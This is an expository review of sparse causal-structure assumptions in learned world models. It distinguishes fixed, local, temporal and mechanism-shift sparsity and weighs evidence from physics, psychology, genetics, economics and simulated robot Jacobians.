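# Sparse causal structure as an assumption in learned world models

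## World models, causal graphs and four kinds of sparsity

A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A robot can use one to compare the predicted results of several movements before making any of them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward by trial and error, also call it a dynamics model. World models are usually dense, meaning that every output may depend on every input. Many researchers suspect that this is wasteful, because the immediate future of most things depends on very little. A cup's next position, for example, depends on the hand holding it and hardly ever on the door across the room. These researchers therefore build a preference for few dependencies, called a sparsity prior, into the model. They hope that it will then learn from less data and keep working when its surroundings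 change.

Whether they are right depends partly on what "sparse" means. Researchers use the word for at least four properties, and an environment can have some of these but not others.

"World model" is also a loose term. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, observes that it names a function rather than an architecture, and that people apply it both to playable video simulators and to the compact predictors inside planning robots. Kim requires a world model to keep a state that summarises more than the current observation, evolves to predict what comes next, and reflects the consequences of the agent's actions. In symbols, the model supplies $p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$, the probability of the next internal state given the present one and the action. A model can easily fail the requirement about actions without anyone noticing. Nam, Mahajan and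 colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that in recordings of an expert at work the situation often nearly determines the action, so a network can fit the recordings well while ignoring its action input.

### One mechanism per variable

Consider as an example a table with a robot gripper and three pucks that slide with little friction. The state variables are the position and velocity of each object, which together are enough to predict what happens next. For simplicity, we combine each object's position and velocity into a single variable, which gives four variables. The action is the command to the gripper's motors. Time advances in short steps, and a prime marks a value one step later, so $s'_2$ is the next state of puck 2.

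A simulator of this table is a function that takes the state and the command and returns the next state. As Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, set out, any such function splits into separate functions, one for each component of the next state. Each of these is a mechanism, the part of the model that produces one variable's next value. The parents of a variable are the current variables and actions on which its next value directly depends. With chance included, the split reads

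$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i p\big(s'_i\mid \mathrm{Pa}(s'_i)\big).$$

*Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2024) defines a causal dynamics model by this product, which requires the next-step variables to be independent of one another given the full current state and action. The causal graph, which records each variable's parents, therefore has arrows only from current variables to next-step variables.

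The graph for the table has the current gripper, three pucks and motor command in a left-hand column, and the next-step gripper and pucks in a right-hand column. With five inputs and four outputs, there are twenty possible arrows. When all the objects are far apart, only five of these represent actual influences. Each object has an arrow to its own next state, since a sliding puck keeps sliding, and the motor command has an arrow to the gripper. When the gripper pushes puck 1, the graph needs three more arrows: gripper to puck, puck to gripper (because the puck pushes back), and command to puck (because a harder push within the step moves the puck further).

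### From planning to causal mechanisms

The two-column drawing is older than modern neural networks. *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* (2011) traces it to Dean and Kanazawa's 1989 dynamic Bayesian networks, and the factored Markov decision process to Boutilier and colleagues in 1995. A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe a decision problem formally, using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The factored version describes a state by several variables, each with its own short list of parents.

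Factoring can make a transition model much smaller. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) uses the example of a computer network, in which the wiring determines the parents of each machine's next status. Suppose twenty machines form a ring, each is either working or down, and each machine's next status depends on its own current status and that of its two neighbours. The network has about a million joint states, and an unfactored table needs a distribution over a million successors for each, while the factored description needs only twenty tables of eight rows.

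Even in this example, a machine's parents can depend on the action. When an administrator reboots a machine, it comes back up whatever state its neighbours are in, so the arrows from the neighbours drop out. In *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*, Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (2000) wrote the probabilities as decision trees instead of full tables. A tree can leave out a variable on the branches where it makes no difference. They reported large savings on several planning problems but also identified classes of problem on which the method did badly. In this early work people supplied the structure by hand, and learning it from data came later.

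A second line of thought came from the study of causality, where economists and philosophers had long asked which relations in a system stay the same when somebody changes the others. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) traces this question back through Judea Pearl and Herbert Simon to Trygve Haavelmo, and answers it with the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules "that do not inform or influence each other". Changing one mechanism leaves the rest as they were, and knowing one gives no information about another. For example, waxing the underside of puck 2 doesn't change how puck 1 slides, and measuring puck 2's friction doesn't help estimate the strength of the gripper's motors.

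The principle applies to mechanisms, not to the values of variables. For example, pucks that keep colliding have strongly correlated motions even though the rules that govern them are independent. The principle also doesn't restrict the number of parents, since a mechanism with twenty inputs can be as autonomous as one with two.

In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), Yoshua Bengio proposed that a learner should form high-level variables, a handful of which are enough at any one time to make a useful prediction, just as a sentence can say something precise in a few words. His example is a pile of blocks about to topple. Nobody can predict where each block will land, but it is easy to predict whether the pile will fall on or off the table if the learner has variables that can represent that outcome. Goyal and Bengio restated the idea in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*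 (2020) as the assumption that a sparse factor graph links such concepts. A factor graph has nodes for variables and nodes for constraints among them, and in a sparse one each constraint involves only a few variables. This assumption differs from an older aim in representation learning, which was to find factors that are independent of one another. A learner that forced the variables for a puck and a gripper to be independent would lose the fact that one pushes the other.

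### Four senses of "sparse"

**Fixed sparsity** means that some arrows are absent from the graph in every state. With $n$ state variables and $m$ action variables,

$$\sum_i |\mathrm{Pa}(s'_i)| \ll n(n+m).$$

For the table, the right-hand side is twenty. Fencing off puck 3 behind a rail that nothing can cross permanently removes the seven arrows that joined it to the gripper, the command and the other pucks, leaving thirteen.

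Without the rail, all twenty arrows stay in the graph. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, explain why with a condition they call structural minimality. Under this condition, one variable is a parent of another if changing the first changes the second for at least one setting of the remaining variables. One possible collision, however unlikely, is therefore enough to add an arrow. They quote the statistician Andrew Gelman, "there are (almost) no true zeros", and conclude that the fixed graph is fully or nearly fully connected in most practical cases.

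**Local sparsity** means that many arrows which exist somewhere are inactive here. Write $\mathrm{Pa}_{s,a}$ for the parents that matter in the neighbourhood of a particular state and action. An environment is locally sparse when, averaged over the situations that the agent meets,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\sum_i |\mathrm{Pa}_{s,a}(s'_i)|\Big] \ll \sum_i |\mathrm{Pa}(s'_i)|.$$

In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) give the example of two billiard balls, which have no arrow between them in the causal graph when they are far apart but gain one just before they collide.

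Authors differ on what to hold fixed. Pitis and colleagues look at regions of states and actions together. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, hold only the state fixed and let the action vary. Suppose the gripper is beside puck 1 and then moves away from it. For Seitzer and colleagues, the arrow from command to puck is active, because another command would have pushed the puck. In a narrow region around the command the gripper received, the arrow is inactive. Holding only the state fixed suits their aim of finding the states in which an agent has control over an object, but it means that two papers can report different local graphs for the same instant.

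**Temporal sparsity** means that something stays the same for many steps and changes only now and then. Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021), in *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, apply this to the hidden state $h_t$, the model's memory of what it cannot currently observe. An agent that has put a key in its pocket needs to store that fact once, and has no reason to revise it until the key comes out again. For a memory with $d$ entries over $T$ steps the condition is

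$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert_0 \ll dT,$$

where the double bars with a zero count the entries that differ from zero. Put the list of active arrows in place of $h_t$, as a row of zeros and ones, and the same formula describes contacts that rarely begin or end.

**Sparse mechanism shift** compares two environments instead of two moments. Schölkopf and colleagues put it as a hypothesis: small changes in a distribution "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" among the mechanisms. For environments $e$ and $e'$ it is a count of the mechanisms that differ,

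$$\#\big\{i : p^{e}(s'_i\mid \mathrm{Pa}(s'_i)) \neq p^{e'}(s'_i\mid \mathrm{Pa}(s'_i))\big\} \ll n.$$

Waxing puck 2 changes one mechanism out of four. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022), Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf used the number of changed mechanisms to score candidate graphs. They reasoned that a wrong graph will make more of its conditional distributions appear to change.

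### How the senses come apart

None of these properties implies another, though fixed sparsity comes close to implying local sparsity. An arrow missing from the fixed graph is missing in every state, so if the fixed graph is sparse, every local graph has few arrows. But if those few arrows are always active, the local graph is no sparser than the fixed one, and the environment is not locally sparse by the formula above. The open table, where any two pucks can collide, is locally sparse even though its fixed graph is not, because the fixed graph contains all twenty arrows but only five are active most of the time.

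A system can also have local sparsity without temporal sparsity, or the reverse. When the table shakes and the pucks rattle against one another, few of them touch at any instant, but which ones touch changes at nearly every step. When the gripper clamps all three pucks together, every arrow is active, and the set of active arrows stays the same for as long as the grip lasts.

Changes between environments are harder to count than the example of waxing a puck suggests. Changing gravity alters one number in the simulator, but it also changes how hard all three pucks press on the table, and therefore the friction on each, so three of the four mechanisms shift. In general, it affects every freely moving object in a scene. This still counts as sparse under one common wording. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes the hypothesis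 as a change in a strict subset of the mechanisms, and three out of four is a strict subset. A learner that hopes to adapt by refitting a small part of its model needs far fewer mechanisms to change.

The number of mechanisms a change affects also depends on how the model is set up. Yu and colleagues give all objects of one class a shared transition function, so the gravity change would alter one function out of two, the pucks' but not the gripper's. If gravity is instead a state variable, only its value changes and every mechanism stays the same, but the fixed graph needs four more arrows, one from gravity to each puck and one to gravity's own next value. Changing a single object can also alter several mechanisms. If puck 2 becomes heavier, whatever strikes it rebounds differently, so the mechanisms of the gripper and the other pucks change too, unless the model includes mass as a variable.

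Seitzer and colleagues suggest a link between two of the senses of sparsity. They argue that natural shifts are sparse partly because agents, and physical processes generally, have limited reach and so can alter only a little of a scene at once. This is a reasonable explanation for a local change such as waxing the pucks, but it does not cover a change in gravity, which affects the whole scene.

### Zeros in the Jacobian

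When a mechanism is differentiable, its missing arrows leave a numerical trace. The Jacobian is the table of partial derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$,

$$J_{ij}(s,a)=\frac{\partial s'_i}{\partial s_j},$$

is the rate at which the next value of variable $i$ responds to a tiny change in the current value of variable $j$; a companion table does the same for the actions. If variable $j$ is not a parent of variable $i$, the entry is zero in every state. Nam and colleagues state local sparsity in this form. Within one regime of interaction, such as free motion, contact or grasping, each mechanism's row of derivatives has few non-zero entries.

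Pandaram and colleagues show that a zero at one point is necessary but not sufficient for an arrow to be absent, whereas a zero at every point is both. A single zero can occur even when the arrow exists, either because the objects are far apart at that moment or because the dependence is flat at that point. In a perfectly head-on collision between two pucks, for example, shifting the striking puck slightly sideways leaves the struck puck's forward speed unchanged to first order, although a larger shift would reduce it.

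Because nobody can check every state, Pandaram and colleagues collected a million steps in each environment and treated an entry as permanently zero if it stayed below $10^{-12}$ throughout. This test can miss a dependence that only a rare collision would activate, so they describe their counts as an upper bound on sparsity. Even so, permanent zeros were rare in their simulated robots. The method also assumes a differentiable simulator, but a hard impact has no derivative at the instant the velocity jumps.

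### Penalties, masks and counting wrong arrows

Adding a sparsity penalty to the training objective makes a learner prefer sparse solutions. The objective becomes prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the learner may give up for simplicity. An L0 penalty counts the non-zero entries, while an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. In a mechanism with two true dependencies of strength 0.9 and a spurious one of 0.05, removing the spurious entry lowers the L0 penalty by 1 but the L1 penalty by only 0.05. Shrinking both true entries to 0.85 leaves the L0 penalty unchanged but lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1, so L1 encourages the learner to underestimate the true effects slightly. Pandaram and colleagues saw something similar when they put an L1 penalty on the Jacobian of a trained network, which became sparser while the network's predictions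 got worse.

L0 is the more faithful measure of "few dependencies", but it is hard to train with. Neural networks learn by following gradients, and a count doesn't provide one, since changing an entry from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the count the same. Gumbsch and colleagues work around this by using gates that receive random noise during training and can close completely, with an approximate gradient for the step between open and closed. Models with discrete variables can penalise the graph directly, and *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) does this by adding a penalty for each parent.

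A learned binary mask applies that idea to neural networks. Each possible arrow has a switch, either 0 or 1, that multiplies the information sent along the arrow. The network learns the probability that each switch is on, samples the switches during training, and is penalized for those left on. If the probabilities are constants, the mask is a fixed graph. Lei and colleagues compute them from the current state at each step, which gives a local graph for that step.

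A sparse model is not necessarily the causal one. Yu and colleagues warn that sparsity constraints alone come with no theoretical guarantee of sound causal structure. For example, pucks 1 and 2 might travel side by side throughout the training data, while only puck 1 hits puck 3. A model that predicts the collision from puck 2 would have as many arrows as the true model, so it would be equally sparse.

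When the true graph is known, the usual score for a learned graph is the structural Hamming distance. In *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013), Peters and Bühlmann define it as the number of pairs of variables for which the two graphs do not have the same type of edge. When nothing on the table touches, the true local graph has five of the twenty possible arrows. A learner that finds four of them and adds two false ones scores 3, one that reports no arrows scores 5, and one that reports all twenty scores 15. Because a graph with no arrows can score fairly well when the true graph is sparse, the distance means little without the number of true arrows.

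The score also counts every error equally, although a missing arrow from the motor command to the gripper makes planning impossible and an extra arrow between two distant pucks may do no harm for a long time. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) calls it the most popular distance between graphs, but objects that it does not account for the models the graphs represent. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) argues that it does not measure performance at all when the graph is meant for working out the effects of interventions. Peters and Bühlmann's alternative counts the causal effects that a user of the learned graph would infer wrongly. The corresponding check for a world model is to change one variable and see whether the right predictions change.

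### Sparse weights and sparse attention

Two other uses of "sparse" in machine learning have little to do with causal graphs. One concerns a network's weights, the numbers it adjusts in training. Engineers often push most of them to zero. Louizos and colleagues had this aim in the work from which Gumbsch and colleagues adapted their random gates. A network with few weights can still have many dependencies. If the five inputs of the table connect to a single hidden unit, and that unit connects to the four outputs, the network has only nine weights, but all twenty dependencies can pass through it. A large network with many non-zero weights, meanwhile, has exactly one parent if a mask blocks every input but one.

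The other concerns attention, the operation by which a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) mixes information between its tokens. Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation, so many designs let each token attend to only some of the rest. Tokens that are not connected in one layer can still exchange information over several layers, so Lei and colleagues count paths through the whole stack before concluding that one object does not influence another. Ordinary soft attention is also an unreliable guide to causes, because it gives irrelevant objects small weights rather than zero weights, and they argue that the true cause is not guaranteed to get the largest weight.

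### The time step and the choice of variables

A graph belongs to a description of a system, with a particular clock and a particular list of variables. Schölkopf and colleagues begin from a differential equation, $d\mathbf{x}/dt=f(\mathbf{x})$, and write it over a tiny interval as

$$\mathbf{x}(t+dt)=\mathbf{x}(t)+dt\cdot f(\mathbf{x}(t)).$$

If the equation describes the real physical mechanisms, one can read the causal structure directly from it. Very little can happen over such a short interval. For example, a puck's next position depends on its own current position and velocity, and contact changes only its velocity.

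If the step is lengthened to a second, the gripper can hit puck 1, which hits puck 2, which hits puck 3, all between one recorded state and the next. The chain of short arrows then becomes a direct arrow from the gripper to puck 3. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016) derives the slow graph from the fast one in this way, by marginalising the unrecorded steps. Slower sampling also creates dependencies within a single time step. A chance wobble of puck 1 at an unrecorded moment can affect both puck 1 and puck 2 by the next record, so their next values stay correlated even given the recorded past, and the product formula with one factor per variable no longer holds. The 2016 paper cites a result of Danks and Plis that even unlimited data generally leave the fast graph undetermined, including when the sampling rate is known and small. In *Causal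 Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming*, Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) therefore return a set of possible graphs along with the most probable one and leave an expert to choose. World models routinely use coarse steps. Those that Nam and colleagues tested predict once every five simulator steps.

The choice of variables matters as much. If each puck's position and velocity are separate variables, the position needs only two parents over a short step. The drawing above merges them, so the combined variable has the parents of both. Local sparsity also depends on whether the pucks' positions are measured from a corner of the table or from the gripper. If they are measured from the gripper, every puck's coordinates change whenever the gripper moves, even if the puck is far away. The motor command then becomes a parent of all three pucks in every state, which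 removes most of the local sparsity even though the physics is the same. Rotating the axes can have a similar effect. These effects become a serious difficulty when a model must find its own variables from camera images alone.

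## Are real environments sparse?

The best-known argument that real environments are sparse comes from the economist Herbert Simon. He proposed in 1962 that complex systems, from molecules to companies, tend to consist of parts whose components interact strongly with each other and weakly with those of other parts. He called such systems nearly decomposable. *Weakly Connected (Simon)*, from the International Society for the Systems Sciences' online collection of quotations, gives a more general version called the "empty world hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, "most things are only weakly connected with most other things", so a description of reality can leave out nearly all possible interactions.

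### Weak links and absent links

Simon's example was a building with perfect insulation on the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. So over a few hours, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over days, it depends on the others only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

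In symbols, the temperature of cubicle $i$ one step later is

$$T'_i = T_i+\Delta t\sum_j r_{ij}(T_j-T_i),$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat passes between cubicles $i$ and $j$. It is large if they share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. The small values matter here. A cubicle beside a room wall has a parent on the other side, so near-decomposability is a claim about the strength of the arrows and not about how many there are. A model that leaves out the weak arrows makes only a tiny error at each step. But run for several days, it wrongly predicts that the rooms will stay at different temperatures forever.

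Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of imaginable systems, but he gave a reason why nature contains so many. A system that forms from stable sub-assemblies evolves much faster than one whose pieces must all come together at once, so the complex things that have had time to evolve are mostly built from parts within parts. This is a good reason to expect weak links between the parts of organisms, firms and machines, but a weaker reason to expect them in a storm, which isn't assembled piece by piece.

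*Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that the 1962 account left out non-linear causes. In a chaotic system, a small difference at the start can become a large difference in the outcome, which makes it doubtful that anyone can disentangle the influences of connected subsystems. A slight nudge to one of the pucks on the table changes the angle at which it strikes the next, and a few collisions later all three are somewhere else. Each step still has few active arrows, so chaos does not make the one-step graph dense. But chaos makes it risky to drop weak arrows from a model that has to predict many steps ahead, because their effects may grow.

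### Contact, scale and design

Most household objects affect one another only by touching, and geometry limits how many can touch at once. A hundred equal pucks form 4,950 pairs, but a puck lying flat has room for at most six neighbours, so no more than 300 pairs can be in contact. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pucks, while the maximum number of contacts grows only linearly. This supports local sparsity but not fixed sparsity. Even local sparsity has exceptions, since magnets act at a distance and a push on one end of a row of touching pucks can move the whole row within a single time step.

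Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, make a similar claim about daily life. They observe that most objects in an ordinary scene are stationary and that agents seldom act on them. Interactions tend to involve a few objects and change only some of their properties.

Lange and Kording's claim holds at the scale of objects and agents. When a vase falls and shatters, a physicist might describe cracks spreading through a network of countless interacting molecules, while the everyday account is that the cat knocked it off the shelf. Lange and Kording see a causal model as a tool for an agent with limited abilities, who may find it useful to treat the world as if it had few causes. They don't claim that the everyday account is the true structure of the world. When a bag of marbles spills across a floor and nobody can follow the separate collisions, people switch to coarser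 variables, such as the average speed of the pile.

This makes the claim hard to refute, because someone who can choose new variables whenever the graph gets dense can often find a set that makes it sparse. It also means that a world model benefits only if someone supplies suitable variables, the objects and agents, or the model finds them itself. The choice of coordinates matters too, as it did when measuring the pucks relative to the gripper removed most of the table's local sparsity. Lange and Kording suggest that there is a preferred frame of reference, because most things in the world are at rest relative to one another.

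Some of the sparsity in real environments comes from human design. Lange and Kording argue that people prefer simple causal explanations and therefore build objects with simple controls, such as a light switch, which allows one well-defined action with one predictable effect. They conclude that a learning system working among human artefacts has an extra reason to share this preference. The argument is convincing for switches, taps and door handles if the system only has to use them, but a robot that repairs the wiring has to deal with a denser causal graph. A simple control can also have many effects, as when a thermostat changes the temperature of every room in a house. A penalty on the number of parents allows for this, because the thermostat adds only one parent to each room's temperature, but a limit on how many variables one variable may influence would rule it out.

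### What people expect of causes

Psychologists have tried to measure people's preference for simple causes. In a typical experiment, a participant sees how often an effect occurs with and without a candidate cause, then judges whether the candidate produces the effect and how strongly. An unseen background cause with strength $w_0$ may also produce the effect. The candidate has strength $w_1$, and both strengths are between 0 and 1. If the two causes act independently, the effect occurs with probability $w_0+w_1-w_0w_1$ when both are present.

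Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, proposed that people come to such tasks already expecting causes to be few and powerful. They called this the "sparse and strong" prior. For causes that produce an effect instead of preventing it, the formula is

$$p(w_0,w_1)\propto e^{-\alpha(w_0+1-w_1)}+e^{-\alpha(1-w_0+w_1)}.$$

The first term is largest when the candidate has full causal power and the background has none, and the second when their roles are reversed. $\alpha$ sets how firmly people hold the expectation. At the value Lu and colleagues used, $\alpha=5$, the prior density is about 74 times higher when one cause has full power and the other has none than when both have full power. Their model accounted for judgments of both how strong a link is and whether it exists. In particular, it explained why people who are asked whether a link exists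 pay less attention to sample size, and more to the power of the cause, than a model without the prior predicts.

Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, tried to measure these expectations without assuming a formula for them. They asked 432 people to imagine testing whether a protein turns a gene on or off. Each participant saw 16 DNA fragments exposed to the protein and 16 not exposed, and estimated both strengths. A computer then generated the next set of data from those estimates, and the process repeated for twelve rounds. If people answer in proportion to what they believe after seeing the data, the influence of the original data fades and their answers settle on what they expected before seeing any data.

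The estimates of the candidate's strength settled within three rounds and ended near 80 out of 100, whether the first data had implied 30 or 70. People expected a strong candidate even when the background cause was also strong, which the formula above makes very unlikely. The experiment therefore supports "strong" but not "sparse". The second conclusion is less certain because estimates of the background cause had not settled after twelve rounds. In the condition where the protein turns genes on, they averaged about 40 or 59 depending on where they started. Yeung and Griffiths consider this a minor problem because they were mainly interested in the candidate, but it matters more for sparsity, which is a claim about both causes together.

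Other experiments also leave the sparse half of the prior uncertain. Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, fitted sixteen variants of such models, some with the sparse and strong prior, to the answers of 73 people. All the models did best when the question asked how strong a relationship was and worst when it asked for a prediction. Because the fit depended so heavily on the wording of the question, a good fit is weak evidence for any particular prior. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2021), in *How Do People Generalize Causal Relations over Objects?*, found that people who watch one stone change another favour simple laws that cover whole categories of objects. But a simple law can involve many causes. For example, the rule that a stone takes the colour of whatever touches it makes every other stone a potential parent.

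Even a clear result would describe people and not their surroundings, because the data came from the experimenters or from participants' own earlier answers, not from a real environment. People's expectation of sparsity would still be indirect evidence that the world is sparse if they had acquired it from a sparse world, and Lange and Kording think this is part of the explanation. But they also connect the expectation with limited attention and working memory, which would push people towards simple explanations in any world. They add that people sometimes see causes where there are none to have a workable model.

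### Many genes and many predictors

Geneticists who study real traits often find many small causes, rather than the one powerful cause expected by the participants who imagined a protein switching on a gene. In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model of complex traits, such as height or the risk of a common disease. In this model, a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly, while peripheral genes affect it by altering the activity of the core genes. Boyle, Li and Pritchard argued that the regulatory networks in cells are so interconnected that nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue has some effect on the trait, and that the peripheral genes together explain most of the inherited variation.

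This claim is causal. People inherit their DNA before the trait develops, so the trait cannot have caused the genetic differences, although researchers still have to separate the effect of one variant from that of its neighbours and from differences in ancestry. But the claim concerns total effects, including those that pass through other genes. Suppose each gene directly regulated only three others, with no overlap. After nine steps, one gene's influence would reach $3^9=19{,}683$ genes, about as many protein-coding genes as humans have. The direct graph would be very sparse, yet almost any gene could affect the trait. A model that predicted the cell's changes in small steps could use the sparse graph, while one that predicted adult height from DNA in a single step would need thousands of causal parents for height. Likewise, a longer time step on the table turns a chain of collisions into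 direct arrows in the graph.

The evidence from economics is about prediction. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, compared sparse and dense models in macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance. Their prior allowed each candidate predictor to have either no effect or an effect that the model shrinks towards zero. They calculated the probability of each combination of predictors given the data. The probability was usually spread over a wide range of models, which often included many predictors, rather than concentrated on one short list. They called the apparent simplicity of such data "the illusion of sparsity".

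In an earlier version of their paper, Giannone and colleagues report that a clearer pattern of sparsity emerged only when the prior strongly favoured very small models. Similarly, a world model trained with a heavy enough sparsity penalty will learn a sparse graph whatever the environment is like, so the graph's sparsity is not evidence about the environment.

These results do not show that economic outcomes have many causes. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018), a summary on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, gives the example of forecasting economic growth from hundreds of potentially useful predictors. A forecaster doesn't need to know what would happen if someone changed one of them. Suppose household confidence drives spending, and forty surveys each measure confidence with some error. The best forecast combines all forty surveys, although none of them causes any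 spending. Conversely, if fifty causes always rise and fall together, a forecaster can use just one of them.

Simon had used the economy as an example of near-decomposability, on the grounds that a commodity's price depends mainly on the prices of a few others and on some aggregates. This is compatible with Giannone and colleagues' findings, since growth is an aggregate to which every industry contributes. Similarly, if a robot sees a puck only through several noisy cameras, its world model may predict best by combining all of them, even if the puck's motion has a single cause.

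### Eight simulated robots

A simulator avoids these ambiguities because its code contains the true mechanisms, and a researcher can differentiate them. In a 2026 AAAI paper, Pandaram and colleagues did this for eight tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a suite of simulated robots commonly used to test reinforcement learning. For each task, they computed the Jacobian over a million steps taken by a trained agent with some random variation in its movements. The table shows how many entries stayed at zero throughout.

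| Task | State variables | Action variables | State entries that were always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball on a string in a cup | 8 | 2 | 0 of 64 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 1 | 0 of 16 |
| Running "cheetah" | 18 | 6 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 4 | 2 | 3 of 16 (18.75%) |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 6 | 2 | 0 of 36 |
| Turning an object with a finger | 6 | 2 | 0 of 36 |
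| Running walker | 18 | 6 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| Swimmer with six links | 16 | 5 | 30 of 256 (11.72%) |

Only four of the eight tasks had any permanent zeros among the state entries, and none had any among the action entries, so every motor command affected every state variable at some point. Pandaram and colleagues conclude that fixed sparsity is unlikely to be a generally useful assumption for tasks like these.

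Mechanics explains much of this density. The cheetah's limbs form one connected body, so a torque at the ankle pushes on the shin, which pushes on the thigh and the torso, and all the joints accelerate within the same step. MuJoCo normally calculates the new velocities first and uses them to update the positions, so the positions have the same dependencies. Many of these effects may be very small, but with a threshold of $10^{-12}$ the test does not separate weak arrows from strong ones, so a robot could fail it completely and still be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

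### Where the permanent zeros come from

The remaining zeros may come mostly from variables that affect only themselves, rather than from separate parts. The cheetah and the walker run across flat, uniform ground, and their state includes their position along it. This position affects only its own next value, because a stride works the same way at ten metres as at twenty. It therefore leaves 17 zeros in its column of an 18-by-18 table, which is the number found for each runner. The swimmer has two such variables, its coordinates in the water, and each leaves 15 zeros in a 16-by-16 table, making 30. The arm swings in a plane where gravity has no effect, so the overall direction in which it points should not matter. That would give three zeros in a 4-by-4 table.

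Pandaram and colleagues do not offer this explanation, which is inferred from the counts and from how the robots are built. It does not fit the cart and pole. The cart's position along its track should also affect only itself and leave three zeros, but there are none. One guess is that the cart hits the end of the track, which would create a dependence on position.

If the inference is right, the four tasks have permanent zeros because the laws of motion are the same everywhere and in every direction, not because some parts of the robot are independent of others. An engineer can use this without learning a graph, by leaving absolute position out of the inputs and predicting only how it changes. Without the columns for absolute position, the four tasks have no permanent zeros.

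### Zeros that come and go

Pandaram and colleagues found clearer evidence of local sparsity, which varied with contact. When the finger pushed its object, the Jacobian had fewer zeros than when the object spun freely. In the ball task, the Jacobian had many zeros while the string was slack and few once the string was taut or the ball was in the cup. For the cheetah, the number of zeros varied with the gait. In each task the share of zeros took only a few distinct values, as one would expect if a robot moves between a few situations such as flight and contact. This favours models that work out a new graph for each state over models that learn a single graph.

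Local sparsity was still limited. Pandaram and colleagues show the share of time that each entry spent at zero for two tasks, reaching and turning an object with a finger. In both, most entries were never zero during an episode. In the reaching task, where the arm touches nothing, no entry ever switched between zero and non-zero.

In the other tasks, entries mostly stayed zero or non-zero for several steps before changing. This is temporal sparsity in the set of active arrows. Pandaram and colleagues suggest using the average duration as a starting point when setting up models that penalise frequent changes, such as those with gates. But the durations are in simulator steps. For a world model that predicts once every five simulator steps, like those of Nam and colleagues, a contact that lasts five steps begins and ends within one prediction.

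### Can an ordinary network find the zeros?

Pandaram and colleagues also trained dense networks, with two layers of 512 units, to predict the next state in each task. Training made the networks' Jacobians somewhat sparser, but their share of zeros stayed orders of magnitude below the true share, even though the test for the networks was more lenient and counted anything below $10^{-6}$ as zero.

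They then tried adding three different terms to the training objective. Two rewarded the network for matching the simulator's whole Jacobian. The third penalised only the entries that should have been zero, which requires knowing in advance which entries those are. All three made the networks sparser without significantly affecting prediction accuracy, but left them far from the true sparsity. The L1 penalty, which doesn't require that knowledge, was the only addition that clearly made predictions worse.

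The result is discouraging for simple penalties, but it leaves open whether sparsity helps. Even giving the network the locations of the zeros improved its next-state predictions only slightly. However, the test data came from the same agents as the training data, and false dependencies do the most harm when conditions change. Pandaram and colleagues expect the leftover dependencies to hurt generalisation and predictions many steps ahead, but they tested neither.

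### From single robots to cluttered rooms

All the data came from trained agents, which visit only some of the states that a robot could reach. The agents also varied in skill, with average rewards of almost 1,000 (the maximum) for the one balancing the pole, 352 for the cheetah and 328 for the walker. The limited range of states cannot explain the shortage of permanent zeros, because the counts are already an upper bound. The amount of local sparsity is less certain, because it depends on how much time an agent spends in contact with things. An unskilled finger that rarely touched its object would produce a sparser record than a skilled one.

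Sparsity also depends on the variables used to describe the task. MuJoCo describes a robot mainly by its joint angles, so a foot's position depends on every angle between it and the torso. Giving each limb segment its own coordinates would change the pattern of zeros, but some density would remain because rigid joints still transmit a push through the whole body in one step. Pandaram and colleagues studied the simulator's full state rather than camera images, for which the corresponding Jacobians do not generally exist.

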